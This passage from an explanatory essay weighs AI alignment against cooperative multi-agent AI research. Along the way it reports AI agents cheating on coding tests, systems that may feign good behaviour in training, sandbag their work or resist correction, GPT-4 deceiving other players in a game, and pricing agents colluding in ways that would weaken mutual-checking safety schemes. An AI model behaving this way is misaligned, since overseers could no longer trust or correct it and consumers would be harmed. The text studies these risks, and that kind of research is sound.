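In reply to Critch's scores, Kosoy had already listed what the choice depends on: how fast each kind of research would advance anyway, how hard each is, whether one has to wait for the other, and how bad the world would be if people could align single systems but not AI as a whole with society. Kosoy feared that in such a world a small minority would take absolute power and abuse it, and that rival factions might go to war. If people couldn't align even single systems, Kosoy expected a future with almost nothing that anyone values. The worse this future is compared with the first, the stronger the case for starting with single systems.

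### Could aligned AI do the cooperation research later?

Kosoy's main argument for starting with alignment is that solving it might also solve cooperation. Once people have an AI system that does what they want, they can ask it to design systems that cooperate well. AI systems that are bad at cooperating would also have a reason to redesign themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy called this plausible rather than certain and wanted more research on it.

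Critch had already called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about social choice to future AI. People who have not studied these questions would find it harder to tell whether an AI system's answers were reasonable.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) took the argument more seriously in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They conceded that aligned assistants might be able to do much of the research on preventing conflict, far faster than people can now, and therefore advised researchers to put aside questions that can wait. They also conceded that alignment research might be the better way to reduce conflict between AI systems, and asked only that some of the effort to prevent AI catastrophes go to research on conflict.

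Some work can't wait, though. An aligned system might commit itself to a bad bargaining position before anyone has asked it to study bargaining, and a binding commitment may be impossible to undo. Clifton and colleagues suggested preparing a manual to help the people who will oversee such systems avoid these mistakes. AI systems could also become misaligned, and resist correction, before they can help much with the research. In that case, only work done in advance would be useful.

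One reason to work on alignment now is that nobody can safely hand over research to an AI system that might secretly do worse work than it can.

### Will companies solve alignment anyway?

Critch expected companies to work hard on alignment because they want their products to follow instructions. If so, a new researcher would add little to alignment and could do more good by working on bargaining. Critch said in 2021 that he would have reason to reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems obey.

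Developers are still trying to make their AI systems follow instructions, but the systems still disobey. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, most of which used an OpenAI model, a few agents cheated on programming tasks even when they worked alone and the rules forbade it. Developers have a strong reason to prevent this, since customers want code that works.

Vaid set tasks that no honest solution could pass, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for everyday work. It also doesn't show that companies had stopped trying, which was Critch's test. But it shows that a strong incentive had not been enough by 2026, which weakens the case for leaving alignment to companies.

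Christiano had given several reasons in 2021 for not relying on them. Few people were working on the problem, so each newcomer increased the total effort by a large proportion. Fields are hard to expand quickly, so it is valuable to train people early, and AI might advance too fast for researchers who started late to catch up. Customers might also be happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job.

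That last worry goes back to *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which Christiano argued that AI systems trained to score well on what people can measure might gradually push aside what people really want. Christiano also warned that some systems might learn to seek influence and behave well in training to get it. If Christiano is right, a catastrophe can result from faults already present in single systems. However, this is a forecast by a participant in the dispute, and people who find it less likely have less reason to put alignment first.

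### Where the money goes

Supporters of cooperative AI also argue that multi-agent problems are neglected. In June 2026 Lewis Hammond announced the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint fund for multi-agent safety and repeated that aligning individual models is not enough. Hammond expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems but expects others to "fall through the gaps". A company that runs a team of agents has good reason to make them work well together, but when agents belong to different companies, nobody is responsible for how they interact. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes such systems as only beginning to appear.

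Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers worried about extinction would neglect multi/multi problems for another three to five years, which looks roughly right. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced the same fund, acknowledged that the company had spent the past decade on individual models and that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation.

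The available figures also suggest that cooperative AI gets much less money than alignment:

- The joint fund will award up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. An earlier grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University $500,000 for the years 2021 to 2025.
- The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, had raised £27 million by February 2026, more than three times as much as the joint fund. It announced its first 60 grants that month.
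- Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that this philanthropic funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That is over 11 times the Cooperative AI Foundation's initial $15 million, although the category is much broader than alignment.

Companies fund both kinds of research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This fits Critch's expectation that companies would fund alignment. But Google DeepMind is a partner in the multi-agent fund, and Schmidt Sciences supports both programmes.

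A small budget doesn't prove that a field should get more money. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks of each project, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If Kosoy is right, the answer has to take into account work that aligned AI would do later. Theoretical research on bargaining between future systems may then be less urgent. It is harder to postpone monitoring the agents that companies have already deployed, or testing the systems those agents use to prove their identity and build a reputation.

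## Does making AI better at cooperating also make it more dangerous?

Most of the skills that help an AI system reach a deal can also help it cheat or threaten the other side. An ability with both helpful and harmful uses is called a dual-use capability. More money for cooperative AI could therefore do harm as well as good, unless researchers can advance the helpful uses faster than the harmful ones.

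### How the same skill helps and harms

Understanding others is one of the four cooperative capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues listed. It can help a negotiator find a deal that suits both sides, or exploit the other side's fears. Deception also depends on it, because a liar has to work out what the victim believes and how to change it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of deception using Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer among them. Killers controlled by GPT-4 avoided being identified more often than killers controlled by smaller models. That result links deception to general ability, but it doesn't show what training for cooperation would do.

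To communicate when interests conflict, an agent must send messages that others believe are honest and notice when others are lying, and a liar needs the same skills. Dafoe and colleagues think that talk alone may still favour cooperation, because a listener who gains nothing from it can ignore it. This protects an agent that has time to learn whom to ignore, but not one that is badly harmed by believing a single lie.

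The ability to punish can protect cooperation or enable extortion. One of the two farmers' agents could protect cooperation by warning the other, "If you pump freely, so will I," or extort it by saying, "Pay me, or I'll drain the aquifer." But an agent that can't punish is easy to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training made language models greedy, while a different method, Advantage Alignment, taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. Agents trained with this method resisted even opponents trained to exploit them.

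### Committing to take nine out of ten

To illustrate commitment, suppose two agents have to divide 10 units and get nothing if they disagree. If neither can commit to a demand, they split the units evenly. The first number in each cell is the first agent's share.

| | Second agent makes no commitment | Second agent commits to taking 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent makes no commitment** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
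| **First agent commits to taking 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If only the first agent can commit, it demands 9, and the second accepts 1 because it would otherwise get nothing. If both commit to demanding 9, their demands add up to 18 and both get 0.

Now suppose both agents can commit, but neither can see whether the other has. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing earns 9(1 − *q*) on average, and not committing earns 5(1 − *q*) + *q*. Committing pays better whenever *q* is below 0.8. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each commits 80% of the time, so they clash 64% of the time, and each gets 1.8 on average. Each would get 5 if neither could commit.

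If the agents can see each other's commitments, each has a reason to commit first. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, introduces this "commitment race".

The same ability to commit can also make possible a deal that benefits both agents. Suppose one agent can spend 2 units to produce 10, but the other agent will end up holding all 10. If the second agent can't commit to sharing, the first has no reason to spend anything, and both get nothing. If the second can commit to handing over 5, the first makes a net gain of 3 and the second keeps 5.

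### Who gets hurt

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the possible harms into three kinds:

- **Harm to outsiders.** People who cooperate with each other can hurt those they leave out. Criminals use reputation systems on the dark web to decide whom to trust, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price low.
- **Better coercion as a by-product.** Research on promises can improve threats, and research on honest communication can improve lying.
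- **Cooperation that needs coercion or competition.** A contract works partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it. Competition between groups has also been one of the strongest forces teaching their members to cooperate, so it may be hard to train one skill without the others.

One way cooperation can harm outsiders is through collusion, although the foundation's course acknowledges that there is no clear technical line between the two. Two sellers who keep their prices high are cooperating as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should, but at their customers' expense. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, therefore recommends caution in using its results. Collusion would also weaken safety schemes in which AI systems check one another.

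Critch worried that cooperation between AIs could leave out all of humanity. Within multi-agent research, Critch saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate, since this might prevent conflicts between fleets of machines from harming bystanders. But the same research could help those fleets cooperate "at the exclusion of humans". People might gradually lose their say and perhaps be replaced by machines that cooperate better and faster. This was partly why Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score.

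Alignment affects whom the machines' cooperation serves. The foundation warns in its course that a misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it had strong influence over others. It advises great care in advancing such abilities until people are confident about solving alignment. This advice supports doing alignment first, at least for these abilities.

### Would better cooperation help on balance?

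Dafoe and colleagues proposed the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall if the gains are widely shared. They gave two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for it, but left the question open for research.

Cooperation can harm outsiders more than it benefits those who cooperate, even if, as one argument holds, the benefit is direct and the harm is only a side effect. Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge $1 more for a loaf. A thousand customers still buy one, paying $1,000 more in total, while 200 others go without. The bakeries gain at most $1,000, but the customers lose more than that, because the 200 miss out on bread that was worth buying at the old price.

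If the customers also became better at cooperating, they might organise a boycott or open their own bakery. The argument therefore depends heavily on improvements in cooperation being widely shared. It is not very reassuring in Critch's scenario, where machines become much better at cooperating with each other than people are.

Dafoe and colleagues also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gets much advantage over the other. But gains in cooperative skill add up, and each party has a reason to help others become better partners. They thought this argument was strongest for coercion that only moves wealth between parties.

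Even then, both sides have to improve at about the same time, and the coercion must not waste what they are fighting over. The division game fails the second condition because, although both agents have equal power to commit, so many of their bargains collapse that their average share falls from 5 to 1.8.

Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence to address the concern about destructive coercion. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them treat each other more carefully. This record is encouraging but short. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 0.5% every year, the world would have had about a 67% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Deterrence also requires a target that can strike back, and people might not be able to do that against a much more capable AI system.

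The historical argument is that large cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic or hostile ones. Single cells joined into bodies, and tribes grew into cities and then states. But a group can succeed at the expense of its members or neighbours, and many states grew by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that competition between groups drove these transitions. History is therefore better evidence that cooperation is powerful than that it is good for everyone affected.

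Christiano raised a different concern, which applies even when everyone benefits. People who cooperate better can deal with their problems better, but they also reach new problems sooner, because human activity causes most of them. He still thought better cooperation was worth having. He considered it a better trade-off than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed, but cautioned that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. For example, people who come to expect betrayal may betray each other first.

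### What experiments have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained AI models to cooperate and then measured whether they became better at coercion or more likely to collude. The closest is *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which used one training method to produce "shapers", agents that act to influence what another agent learns. Each shaper was paired with an ordinary learner, which adjusted to its own results but did not try to influence its partner. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The table shows average points per round after training.

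| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got its opponent to keep cooperating while it defected more and more. In the Stag Hunt, shaping helped both players equally. For the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's payoffs, making mutual cooperation its best outcome. The opponent's average payoff rose from 0.10 to 2.86.

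The skill was therefore dual-use, and the shaper's goal determined how it treated its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence is limited to one small model choosing between two moves, with no conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained a separate shaper for each game, so they didn't test whether a shaper trained to cooperate would be better at exploiting an opponent later.

Agents can also learn to collude without any training in cooperation. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised pricing agents' instructions to increase the agents' profits. The agents came to keep prices high more consistently without an explicit agreement, and continued to do so in markets with different demand.

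Instructions can discourage collusion, but they don't always work as intended. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports pricing experiments with a distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Telling it to collude made collusion 38% more profitable. Telling it to avoid collusion reduced profits but raised the prices consumers paid. Similar instructions worked better on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction against collusion lowered prices in some pairings to about $1.03–1.05, close to the cost of production and below the normal competitive price.

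### Speeding up the safer parts

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course compares differential progress to having seat belts before fast cars. For cooperative AI, the aim is to advance skills that benefit people in many settings faster than skills equally useful for threats or manipulation. At a seminar in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series (2022), Clifton and Martin urged the foundation to adopt this aim. They added that researchers would need a way to measure such progress, and their own work on that was at an early stage.

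Researchers can try to build the aim into their tests. In the board game Diplomacy, players fight over a fixed prize, so one can do better only if another does worse. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the rules so that players also score for looking after their own people. Skilled play should then depend more on cooperation among all players than in the original game.

Another approach separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli gives the example of a system that can deceive but isn't inclined to. Researchers might therefore make systems better at understanding others while training them not to manipulate anyone.

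More cooperativeness isn't always better, though. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places cooperativeness on a scale that runs from an agent refusing to share or coordinate, even when its task calls for it, to an agent sacrificing its task for the sake of others. The Cooperative AI Foundation also notes that a tendency to punish can support cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another.

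Propensities may also be less stable than capabilities. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered agents the means to collude and told them that colluding would be unfair to others. Whether the agents refused depended on how the researchers framed the offer. Tilli also cautions that today's models get their propensities mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so these may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. Anyone who can retrain a well-behaved system may also be able to change its propensities while keeping its capabilities.

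Dafoe and colleagues suggested favouring multilateral commitments, which take effect only when every party consents, over unilateral ones. An agent limited to multilateral commitments couldn't bind itself in advance to taking 9 of the 10 units. It could still sign a contract to split the units evenly or to share what the other agent's investment produced.

But consent protects only the parties who sign. The two bakeries' price agreement is also multilateral, so this approach does more to prevent threats than collusion. It would also rule out some useful unilateral promises, such as a promise to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other player does. Unilateral and multilateral commitments can also be hard to tell apart. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state binds itself to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote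 once enough other states have done the same. Each state acts separately, but together their promises work like a contract.

Another option is to make threats less harmful when they occur. An agent with a surrogate goal treats the loss of something unimportant as a real loss, so that others threaten that instead of what its principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests prompting and fine-tuning as ways to give language-model agents such goals.

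### Is the research worth the risk?

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges in its course that the question of what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to design safeguards against dangers that haven't appeared yet. Under a high-priority funding area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation invites research on how far beneficial cooperative skills can be developed ahead of harmful ones. It has also given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor for work in 2025 and 2026 on ways to measure AI systems' coercive capabilities.

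In the meantime, the course recommends judging risks case by case, whenever researchers choose a project or decide whether to publish. Researchers often can't take back a published result, so the course advises them to lean towards caution and consult colleagues who care about safety. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of people who want their own field to advance.

Tilli defended the field by arguing that others are developing these abilities anyway. Tilli thinks the field should study them as they emerge and help direct them towards good uses, rather than advance each one. The pricing experiments fit this defence, since optimising for profit was enough to produce steadier collusion.

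The defence works better for studying dangerous abilities than for improving them. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that multi-agent research is neglected. If companies would soon develop an ability without the field's help, the field deserves little blame for the harm or credit for the benefit. To make both arguments, supporters have to show that companies will develop the dangerous skills anyway but neglect the safeguards. That is plausible for safeguards such as the monitoring of agents that belong to different companies. It is harder to show for a new way of making commitments, which could be both neglected and dangerous.
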